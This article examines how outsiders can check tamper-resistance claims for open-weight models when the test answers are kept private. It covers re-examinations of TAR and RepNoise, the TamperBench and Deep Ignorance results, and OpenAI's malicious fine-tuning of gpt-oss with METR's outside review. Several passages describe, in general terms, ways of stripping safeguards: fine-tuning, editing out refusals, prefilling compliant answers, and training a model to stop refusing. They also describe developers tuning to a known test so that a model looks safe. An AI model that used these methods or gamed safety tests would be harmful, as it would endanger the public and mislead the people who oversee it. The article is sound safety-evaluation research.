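# Checking privately graded tamper-resistance results for open-weight AI models

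## What a tamper-resistance result consists of, and which parts cannot be published

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts so that the model produces useful output, and a large language model has billions of them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. Most open-weight releases leave out the training data and code, which is why Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer the term to "open source". A developer can open a closed model at any time, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied. When outside testers found in 2025 that an update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien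 and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite this rollback as a remedy that open-weight developers do not have.

Developers build in safeguards to keep their models from helping people make weapons or break into computer networks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests with filters and close the accounts of people who make them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can switch the filters off, so the safeguards have to be in the weights. A developer can train the model to refuse, try to remove hazardous knowledge after training (unlearning), or filter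 that knowledge out of the training data.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes while running) to remove a safeguard or regain a capability. The usual method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, and it works well. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) lists the return of supposedly unlearned dangerous capabilities among its effects, and Tse and colleagues cite unlearning methods that broke after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model's recovered capability is how well it performs on hazardous tasks after tampering.

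A tamper-resistance claim states that a safeguard holds against a given kind and amount of tampering. The amount matters because, as Casper and colleagues point out, enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a defence can only make the attack more laborious. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) defines tamper resistance by comparing the safeguarded weights, θ, with the weights after an attack, θ′. For hazardous knowledge, its safety metric is the model's error rate on a set of hazardous-topic questions, so if the tampered model answers a share R of them correctly, the metric equals 1 − R. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the metric for θ′ stays high across a broad range of strong attacks, each within a limit on computing power such as 500 fine-tuning steps, where one step is one update of the weights on a small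 batch of examples. The paper also requires the model to remain useful, since a developer could defeat every attack by overwriting the weights with noise. A complete result therefore also includes the model's score on harmless subjects, which does not need to be kept secret.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer releases a safeguarded open-weight model and fully describes a fine-tuning attack on it, giving the training data, the number of steps and the settings. The developer reports that after this attack the model answers 60 of 200 open-ended biology questions correctly (30%) on a private test, compared with 124 (62%) for an unprotected model. A private test is a set of questions, reference answers and grading rules that its holder does not publish. A reference answer is the correct answer or scoring rubric used to grade a response.

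An outsider who wants to check the result downloads the model and repeats the attack. The developer lends her the 200 questions under a confidentiality agreement but keeps the reference answers and the grading rules. She runs the questions on her tampered copy but cannot grade the 200 responses.

The case and its figures are invented, but question format affects how to read any real score. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing scores 25%, so 30% would mean that the attack had recovered almost nothing. Guessing rarely works on open-ended questions, so 60 correct answers are 60 pieces of hazardous knowledge that the attack recovered or the safeguard never removed.

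### From the weights to the score

The developer's reported score of 30% depends on the released weights, the attack, the test questions, the model's responses, and the grades. An outsider can check the score only to the extent that she has access to each of these.

An open-weight model's weights are public by definition, but the comparison model's may not be. If a developer releases only the safeguarded version, no one else can check the 62% or the size of the safeguard's effect.

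Most details of the attack can also be published, and a tamper-resistance claim means little without them. *TamperBench* (2026), which runs nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, reports that studies in the field differ so much in their attacks, their assumptions about the attacker and their metrics that there is a crisis of reproducibility. There is a case for withholding some details, though. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) says evaluators should be careful about sharing techniques that draw out a dangerous capability, especially if finding them took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation. Describing standard fine-tuning with standard software would help an attacker little, but releasing a training set that experts assembled for the purpose would help a good deal, as would releasing the tampered model's weights, which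 would spare the attacker all the work.

The questions are much harder to publish. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) sort knowledge into three levels: green for general science, red for directly dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for smallpox, and yellow for knowledge just short of red. They published only yellow questions because they judged that a public collection of truly sensitive information would itself make attackers more capable. Even a list of topics can be too sensitive to publish, and they note that some areas of biology cannot appear in an open benchmark. Their solution is a proxy test, which can be published because it measures less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in for the hazardous kind. Developers who want to measure red knowledge directly have to keep their questions private or show a sample with the dangerous parts blacked out.

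Questions also stay private to keep models from being trained on them. Shevlane and colleagues observe that a test on the open internet tends to end up in training data, and that a developer could also deliberately train on it to pass. A safeguard tuned to 200 known questions might hold only on those questions.

Reference answers are harder to release than the questions or any other part of a result. They pose an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information, because experts have checked them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives examples of what a developer should not disclose: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to get through critical parts of an attack, and little-known details of particular pathogens. A model's own output helps an attacker less, because a novice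 without the reference answers cannot tell which of its confident paragraphs are right.

Publishing the answer key carries a further danger for open-weight models. Shevlane and colleagues call such datasets dual-use because other people can fine-tune models on them, and fine-tuning is the attack that a tamper-resistance claim is about. Two hundred hazardous questions with verified answers are a small training set for removing the safeguard under test. It is uncertain how much this would help an attacker. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they leave open whether a shortage of suitable training data holds attackers back. If it does, publishing the key would help them.

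A developer can safely publish refusals and nonsense, but not a correct response to a hazardous question, because it contains the same information as the reference answer. *BioDisclose* (Zhu, Liu and Gu, 2026) grades responses to biomedical requests on a four-level scale. The top level is a coherent workflow with the main materials, the steps in order and the operating conditions, so a response that earns it should not be published. The paper's public descriptions of its test scenarios replace the restricted materials and quantities with abstract placeholders. This also makes a developer's grading hard to check, because the developer can show the responses it marked wrong but has to hide the ones it marked right. In the invented example, if the outsider's copy behaves as the developer reported, about 60 of her 200 responses are correct and hazardous, and she does not know which.

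Grades are safer to publish than responses. A list of marks, one per question, reveals little while the responses stay private, and a developer can describe its grading without revealing any biology. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of questions, their format, the origin of the grading criteria, the qualifications of human graders and how far they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, they also ask which model it was and whether anyone compared its grading with that of people. The grading rules are riskier to publish, since a rubric can reveal the name of a reagent that earns a point.

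A public report can nearly always include the final score. Shevlane and colleagues caution that a result showing a new weapon to be feasible could encourage others to pursue it, but a percentage on a test of existing knowledge seldom has that effect. A percentage alone conveys little, however. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's report gives too little detail for a reader to tell whether the questions ask for simple facts or something harder, or whether a high-level summary counts as a correct answer. A sample question would help. McCaslin and colleagues print a model of one, with the pathogen's name and about 600 words of laboratory protocol redacted and a note that the question is of about average difficulty for the test.

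### Where open weights make a difference

An outsider could not repeat the attack on a closed model. She could send it prompts, and some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but she could not edit the weights or internal activations, or be sure that the server was running the version described in the developer's report. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not allow others to replicate its results, since the developer may have used private versions of the model, private software around it or private tests. With an open-weight release, the model is no longer private. Repeating the attack still costs money, and Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A university group or government institute can find both, but it would still lack the answer key, so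 grading may be the only step it cannot do.

When the test is harmless enough to publish, every part of the result can be public. Tamirisa and colleagues released their models and code, and measured recovered capability on the public WMDP questions, whose answer key is also public. Anyone with the hardware can compute the score from the weights without asking permission.

### Regrading, rerunning and retesting

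People speak of "reproducing" a result when they mean one of several checks, and these find different faults.

Regrading means scoring the same responses again. It can reveal a careless grader, a rubric that two competent people read differently, or an AI grader that rewards fluent but wrong answers. It will not reveal a weak attack, because the responses still come from the same tampered model. In the invented example, a second grader would score the developer's original 200 responses, which only the developer has.

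A rerun repeats the same attack and the same test. It can reveal that the released weights differ from the ones the developer tested, that the report left out a setting, or that the 30% was a lucky run. Every detail of the test has to match, which can be difficult even when the questions are public. Li and colleagues describe WMDP as 4,157 questions, while Tamirisa and colleagues count 3,668. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) deals with this by fixing one dated version of the benchmark's chemistry questions and using the answer labels that come with it. The outsider has new responses and needs only a grade for each to complete a rerun. If the developer's own grader scores them and she gets 45%, the difference comes from the attack or from chance. If she uses a different grader, the difference could also come from the grading, and she would have to regrade the developer's responses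 to tell. Getting the same score again doesn't show that the grading is right, since a rerun with a grader that is too strict will return the same misleadingly low 30%.

Retesting is checking the claim with a new attack or a new test, and it is the check most likely to overturn a claim, because a real attacker is under no obligation to use the developer's recipe. Casper and colleagues find that authors of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best defence that other teams have attacked held for only several hundred steps. (Examples convert into steps only if one knows the batch size, which is a good reason to state an attack in full.)

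Regrading or rerunning a test can show that its scores are accurate without showing what caused them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a finding that filtering biohazard text out of the training data made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning as methods applied after training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) re-examines results of this kind by O'Brien and colleagues. It reproduces the apparent resistance with little computation in an unfiltered model by changing its parameterization, the way the weights encode what the model computes. Two models with the same information can respond very differently to each fine-tuning update. If parameterization explains the original result, the filtered model's slow relearning may have had little to do with missing knowledge,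 even if every score was accurate.

### Four ways to supply the missing grades

Researchers and developers who accept that some answer keys must stay private still disagree about what should take their place.

- Public tests: a claim should rest on questions and answers that anyone can rerun, even if the questions are only a proxy for the real hazard.
- Developer grading with outside review: the developer, which already holds the hazardous material, should do the grading, and outside experts should examine its methods, as happened with OpenAI's gpt-oss models.
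- A trusted third party: an independent body should hold the private test and run a grading service, returning scores on the models or responses that others send to it.
- Technical proof: the grader should produce cryptographic or hardware-backed evidence that a fixed, hidden test ran on the stated model or responses, so that outsiders can check the computation without seeing the answers.

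## The case for public tests that anyone can rerun

Supporters of public tests point out that several published claims of tamper resistance have shrunk or failed, and that outsiders found the problems because they had the weights, the attack code and the test. If the answer key had been private, they could have repeated the attacks but would have had no scores to compare. The best-documented case is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024.

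### The TAR claim of 2024

TAR trains a model against simulated attackers. The developer first suppresses the hazardous knowledge with an ordinary safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activations on hazardous text. In each round of training, the method then runs a short fine-tuning attack on the model, measures how much the attack recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. Formally, it searches for the weights θ that minimise

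λ₁ · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over a set of such attacks. For hazardous knowledge, the loss L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions on hazardous text are close to random. L_retain is low when the model keeps its harmless abilities, and the two λs weight the two losses.

In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues claimed that their safeguard withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps. They reported tests against 28 attacks and measured recovered capability on WMDP's multiple-choice questions.

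### What changed when outsiders reran it

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful questions and answers into random noise. They chose these two because both original papers stated which attacks the defence should withstand and what would count as failure.

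They first reran three of the original attacks on TAR with few changes. They used the released code and weights (an updated version of the weights, at the request of TAR's developers) and ran each attack five times, with the training examples in a different random order each time. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions, the same as guessing. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45%. In the reruns, the best of five attempts passed 60% for all three attacks, close to the score of the same model without TAR.

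The originally reported scores all fell within the range of the five new runs. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported accurate numbers that gave the wrong impression, because an attacker who fails once can try again. RepNoise had the same weakness. Its developers had found that after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions. Their code always presented the examples in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the worst of five runs was almost as harmful as the unprotected model at two of the three learning rates they tried. (The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights.)

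Reading the code exposed faults that could not be seen from the scores alone. In RepNoise, 75.3% of the test questions also appeared in the data used to train the defence and to attack it. In TAR, a software library appeared to undo the shuffling the developers had asked for, which would explain why their runs varied so little.

Qi and colleagues then made slightly larger changes. Replacing the developers' own fine-tuning program with a widely used standard one made the attacks succeed more consistently, as did common techniques for keeping the early steps of training stable. TAR seems to have worked partly by making an attacker's first few updates so large that they damaged the model, which a more careful attacker could avoid.

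They also found that the first released version of TAR had never lost all of the knowledge it appeared to lack. When they put the WMDP questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o pick out its answer from the full reply, accuracy rose from chance to above 45% without any tampering. The updated version did not have this problem, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

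One proposed test for telling removed knowledge from hidden knowledge is to fine-tune the model on unrelated data. If the knowledge returns, it had only been hidden. When TAR was fine-tuned on the biology text its developers had wanted it to retain, its score on the hazardous-topic questions largely recovered.

The 2024 paper's main table also obscured a weakness by averaging over all 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on the same fine-tuning method with the same dataset. Another kind of fine-tuning, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters, largely broke the safeguard in the developers' own tests. It accounted for only two of the 28 attacks, so it barely moved the average, even though an attacker would choose the method that works. Qi and colleagues could make this criticism because the paper also listed its results attack by attack. They recommend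 that developers report the worst case over repeated runs.

Tamirisa and colleagues have since revised their paper. They now cite the re-examination, thank five of its authors for discussions, and claim resistance to attacks of "hundreds of steps". They report 26 attacks, each repeated with different random seeds. After these attacks, TAR scores 35.2% on average on WMDP's biology questions, against 70.5% for the unprotected model. TAR also lowers accuracy on harmless subjects by 10.6 percentage points, averaged over three hazard areas. The 35.2% is still an average, but the revised claim is much smaller than the one from 2024.

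### Wider searches and simpler attacks

Public weights and tests also let other groups attack many defences in the same way. *TamperBench*, the suite of nine attacks on 21 models, focuses on refusal. Its main measure is StrongREJECT, a public test that rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model complies with harmful requests. For each model and attack, an automated search tries 40 combinations of settings. It keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

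Without that limit, the search would favor broken models. In one unrestricted case, a model's MMLU-Pro accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, so its compliance would have been of little practical use. With the limit, each of the 21 models had at least one attack that raised its score above 0.74.

Five of the 21 carried a published defence, using weights released by the defence's own developers. Of these, TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. However, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the unprotected model, so some of its apparent resistance may be lost ability. *TamperBench* also applied seven defences from scratch to three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. When the search tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack, the harmfulness score on one model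 fell from 0.56 to 0.07, but the full-strength attack still succeeded. A developer can use the same public tools to find out where a defence stops working.

A public test suits a search this large. Forty trials for each of nine attacks on 21 models comes to 7,560 scored runs, and if the test were private, whoever held the answer key would have to grade all of them.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, asked whether an attacker needs fine-tuning at all. They tested TAR and SEAM, a safeguard meant to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the whole model, against two methods that take less computing: editing out the internal signal that makes a model refuse, and supplying the first few words of a compliant answer. They ran the tests on versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and scored the results using three public sets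 of harmful requests and a publicly available AI judge. Supplying the opening words had only a modest effect on models of this size. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the editing attack.

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13 → 85 | 5 → 97 | 7 → 97 |
| SEAM | 2 → 73 | 0 → 96 | 1 → 93 |
| TAR | 5 → 26 | 4 → 62 | 29 → 33 |

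These results need some care because Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both safeguards. They also trained TAR to protect refusals, and its developers had reported much weaker results for that use than for hazardous knowledge. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the attack worked, which favors the attacker. However, ten versions chosen using separate requests achieved, on average, 85% of the success rate of all 96.

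The paper's figures for TAR are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives success rates below 10% before the attack, but TAR starts at 29% on HarmBench. For what should be the same full search against TAR on HarmBench, one table gives 33% and another 77%. Since the requests and the judge are public, another group could train the same safeguard and check which figure is correct.

### How proxy tests make reruns possible

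The work on TAR's biology safeguard could not have been done so openly if WMDP had contained instructions for making weapons. Li and colleagues built it with academics and technical consultants, who wrote the questions and filtered out sensitive material before release. The biology questions cover six areas, including dual-use virology, virus engineering and research on viral vectors (viruses adapted to carry genes into cells). One question asks which vector works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also need to know.

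The test depends on the assumption, stated by Tamirisa and colleagues, that a safeguard restricting expert knowledge close to the hazard will also restrict the hazardous knowledge itself.

Alongside the questions, Li and colleagues assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the proxy topics and 66,360 on general biology. Researchers use the first collection both as the "forget set", the material a safeguard should suppress, and as training data for attacks that try to bring it back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. Other groups could then use them for the cost of computing.

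*Deep Ignorance* makes one of the strongest tamper-resistance claims to date and shows how much a public test can support. O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents on dual-use biology out of the training data and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Their stricter filter used a list of technical terms and removed about 8% of the documents. A looser filter sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI classifier to decide which to keep.

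A model can often guess the answers to WMDP without reading the questions. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, and three language models that saw only the four options scored between 50% and 55%. One of the three had a training cutoff before WMDP's release, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

O'Brien and colleagues then made two cleaner versions. In the first, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. In the second, the model rates how likely each of the four answers is as a reply to the question, without seeing the other three. They dropped 197 questions that make no sense in that form, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which left 1,076.

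The unfiltered model scored 73% on the 405 guessable questions and 43% on the other 868, so its 53% on the full test overstated its knowledge. The strictly filtered model scored 35% on the 868 questions and about 24%, which is chance level, on the 1,076.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models resisted better than the unfiltered model and the other safeguards in all but one comparison. According to the paper, they resisted for more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Ten earlier papers tried to draw dual-use biology knowledge out of similar models by fine-tuning, and their longest attack ran for 3,000 steps.

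The filtered models also passed a check like the one TAR had failed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly undid a rival safeguard added after training. But every model failed when the attacker combined fine-tuning with a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues caution that their attacks give only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

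The researchers released the filtered models, the unfiltered comparison model and the code, but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Outsiders can therefore measure the effect of the filtering as well as the final score. The later challenge to such results depended on parameterization, and retests of that kind need working models and a test that anyone can run.

### The objection that a proxy is not the hazard

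Critics reply that a public test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. WMDP tests factual knowledge, but someone trying to build a weapon would also need laboratory skill and the ability to work out why a step had failed. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a model's real contribution might depend on interpreting images or using software tools, which multiple-choice questions do not test.

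A defender can also tailor a defense to the proxy, deliberately or not. O'Brien and colleagues drew the terms for their filter from the forget set, which includes papers that Li and colleagues used to write the WMDP questions. Such a filter would probably be good at removing the knowledge those questions test. Whether it also removes the most dangerous knowledge depends on how much of that knowledge appears in the same documents or builds on the same facts, and no harmless test can measure this directly.

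As a proxy, WMDP is better at refuting a claim of tamper resistance than at confirming one. If tampering restores a model's score, the safeguard has failed at the task its developers set, even if WMDP tracks weapons work only loosely. If the score stays at chance, we can conclude that the model lacks dangerous knowledge only if that knowledge depends on the kind WMDP tests. The corrections to TAR are therefore well supported, while the positive result in *Deep Ignorance* depends on that extra assumption.

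Another complaint is that models can do well or badly on a public test for reasons unrelated to what they know. O'Brien and colleagues trained some filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting the scores to drop, but on several measures the scores rose. They suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions.

Supporters of public tests reply that private tests have such faults too, and that few people can find them. Because outsiders could read the WMDP questions, they discovered that the longest option is often correct. A developer with a private test written in the same style might report inflated scores for years without knowing it. Public tests also let people check specific explanations for a low score. To test whether the filtered models scored low only because they were unfamiliar with multiple-choice questions, O'Brien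 and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 practice documents. Both gained about two percentage points, so the gap between them remained.

The objection that developers could train on the test is harder to answer, since a developer could suppress a model's answers to the published questions and leave similar knowledge intact. New questions would expose this, because a developer that can't predict them has to suppress knowledge of the whole subject. Harmless questions are fairly easy to write. For one of their experiments, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers.

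Public tests still use proxy questions in place of dangerous ones, so their results may not show how a model would do on the dangerous questions. An organization that holds both kinds of question could help by scoring the same tampered models on each and publishing how closely the results agree, without releasing the dangerous questions. Outsiders would still have to trust its scores, but they would know how far they can rely on the public test.

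### Releasing a test in tiers

A test can be partly public. Zhu and colleagues publish the grading rubric, code and aggregate results of *BioDisclose*, their four-level test of how much dangerous detail a model gives away, and restrict access to the sensitive prompts. Outsiders can read how the levels differ, run the code on their own harmless prompts, and look for mistakes in how it scores responses. They would need the restricted prompts to rerun the full test. A middle tier could hold hashed reference answers, which are scrambled so that a program can check for a match but nobody can read them directly, although hashing has its own weaknesses.

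Access to WMDP is already partly tiered. Its questions are public, but researchers have to register to download the biology forget set, so somebody has to decide who may register.

A tamper-resistance test could have a public tier with the 868 or 1,076 cleaned WMDP questions and a restricted tier with more dangerous ones. Anyone could repeat the attack and check the public score. If that score matched the developer's, it would be some evidence that the developer had described the attack accurately and released the correct weights, but not that the restricted questions had been graded correctly.

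### How many claims rest on public tests

There is no complete count of tamper-resistance claims by type of test. *TamperBench* puts the number of proposed defences in the dozens, and O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP's biology questions as a widely used test of safeguards. TAR, RepNoise and *Deep Ignorance* all base their claims on public tests and do not depend on private ones, but three papers are too few to show that no defence paper depends on a private test.

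Private tests are more common when developers assess the risks of their own releases, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. In these assessments, missing details about the attacks can also hinder comparison. O'Brien and colleagues mention the extensive fine-tuning attacks in OpenAI's study but could not compare them with their own because OpenAI had not reported the number of examples, the batch size or the number of steps.

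## The case for developer grading with outside review

An outsider who attacks a model and recovers little hazardous knowledge may have run a weak attack. Even the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* needed little hardware, and a well-funded attacker could use thousands of times as much. The developer of a large model has the computing power, training software and staff for a far stronger attack. It also holds private tests and the dangerous answers to them, and if it does the grading itself, no other organization needs a copy.

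People who favor this arrangement propose a methodology review, in which outside experts assess how a developer ran its tests without running the tests themselves. The public then does not have to take the developer's word for the result. Even without seeing the answer key, a biologist can often tell from a description whether a test measures laboratory skill or textbook knowledge, and a machine learning researcher can tell whether an attack was half-hearted. McCaslin and colleagues accept that developers are often best placed to interpret their own results, because they know both the model and the test, but add that outsiders cannot judge a conclusion unless the developer explains its reasoning. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats outside evaluations as additional evidence for a developer's claims.

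The fullest example is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that it released in August 2025.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to build the most dangerous model that a capable attacker could make from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They call the method malicious fine-tuning.

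They first removed the model's refusals using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give responses that earn a reward. They rewarded responses that complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model could keep its scores on general science tests.

Then they tried to raise the model's ability in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to search the web as it reasoned and gave it a mixture of public and private data. The public data included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions, so the attack trained on the test that academic groups use for scoring. The private data included material on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, which OpenAI had developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The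 researchers therefore had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into procedures from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, where the player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string.

The study assumes a technically skilled attacker who has strong training infrastructure, can collect hazardous data and can spend at least a million dollars on computing, but could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers also used OpenAI's own software for training reasoning models, which few real attackers could match. To avoid helping attackers, they described the procedure only in general terms and did not release the fine-tuned weights.

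The study measured worst-case capability after tampering. The first stage removed the model's refusals. OpenAI claimed that the model stayed below a certain level of danger even without refusals and with its skills improved, not that a safeguard held. Outsiders have the same difficulty checking this as they do a tamper-resistance claim, since a weak attack or overly strict grading would make the model look safer than it is.

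### The tests and their graders

OpenAI used four biology tests of its own.

| Test | Task | Source of the questions | Expert score for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Write detailed answers about the stages of making a biological threat | Private, written with Gryphon Scientific | about 20% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Answer multiple-choice questions that call for hands-on experience | Private, written with Gryphon Scientific | 80% |
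| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Explain how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure | 108 questions adapted from a public test | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in procedures that scientists have used themselves | Written by scientists from procedures that are not online | 36.4% |

Of the biology tests, an outsider with the weights could attempt only ProtocolQA, and would need OpenAI's open-ended version to compare scores. The cybersecurity half of the study is much easier to repeat because its challenges came mostly from public competitions.

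AI models graded the long-form and ProtocolQA answers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, as the long-form grader. OpenAI compared its grading with a trusted biosecurity expert's and revised the rubric in response, but the card doesn't give their rate of agreement. The comparison with expert scores is also unclear, because Wallace and colleagues describe 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert score, while the card describes it as the experts' consensus score and puts the median expert at 42%.

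### What the study found

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model reaches High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI had already placed o3 below that level, so Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse. The fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three biology tests.

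It did not beat o3 in cybersecurity either. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. It mostly failed through ordinary mistakes, such as wasting time on slow commands or dropping a promising approach too early.

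To estimate how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download, the researchers also compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which were among the strongest open-weight models at the time. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four in biology, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. The other models had neither malicious fine-tuning nor the same web tools, so the comparison probably understates what an attacker could do with them, which supports OpenAI's conclusion that its release added little. Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on this kind of comparison alone, since a series of releases could each add little and still reach a dangerous level together.

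OpenAI removed hazardous biosecurity material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets. It did not make the same reduction for its closed model o4-mini. After the same training to stop refusing requests, the two models' scores differed about as much in biology as on general tests. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They add that an attacker may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text.

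The apparent conflict between this result and *Deep Ignorance* may come from the different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues trained models to compare with and without their filter. OpenAI compared two different products, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect. The only difference in biology data that Wallace and colleagues name is the thinning of those datasets, so OpenAI's comparison does not show what removing the hazardous documents achieved. Wallace and colleagues say that restoring the filtered documents might make their attack stronger, but they did not try it.

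### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit; and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. METR (2025) published its own account in October.

OpenAI first gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the fine-tuning data and tasks, and transcripts of test sessions. They could then question the researchers in a one-hour meeting. The draft's results and the transcripts came from a fine-tuned o4-mini, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments after receiving the reviewers' comments. The reviewers could therefore improve those experiments beforehand, but they had no gpt-oss results to examine at that stage.

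OpenAI also limited what the reviewers could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or a company that retrained the model heavily for legitimate biology and then released the result.

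METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of the four biology tests OpenAI was using at the time on which o3 still fell short of the expert score. A model's ProtocolQA score could therefore decide whether OpenAI treated it as High. METR asked for further checks, and it reports that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and reran it on every model.

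METR does not explain the fault. OpenAI says it reran o3 with a list of blocked websites, which suggests that models with web access may have been able to look up the published procedures. The fault had made the models look more dangerous than they were, so correcting it helped OpenAI's case. Other urgent recommendations worked against that case. At METR's request, OpenAI added training data that resembled ProtocolQA, which could only strengthen the attack, and reported how much of the model's failure came from refusing.

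OpenAI and METR count the outcome differently. OpenAI reports that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. METR takes these figures to mean that OpenAI acted on 9 of METR's own 17 recommendations. METR's table lists 8, made up of 5 of 7 on strengthening the attack, 2 of 6 on tests, none on mitigations and 1 of 3 on other information. The total would be 9 if it included one urgent recommendation that METR counts as only partly addressed.

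OpenAI's totals are also hard to reconcile with METR's. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other two reviewers made five. But METR made six of the 12 urgent ones, which leaves six for the other two. Some recommendations may have overlapped, but neither OpenAI nor METR explains the discrepancy in its account.

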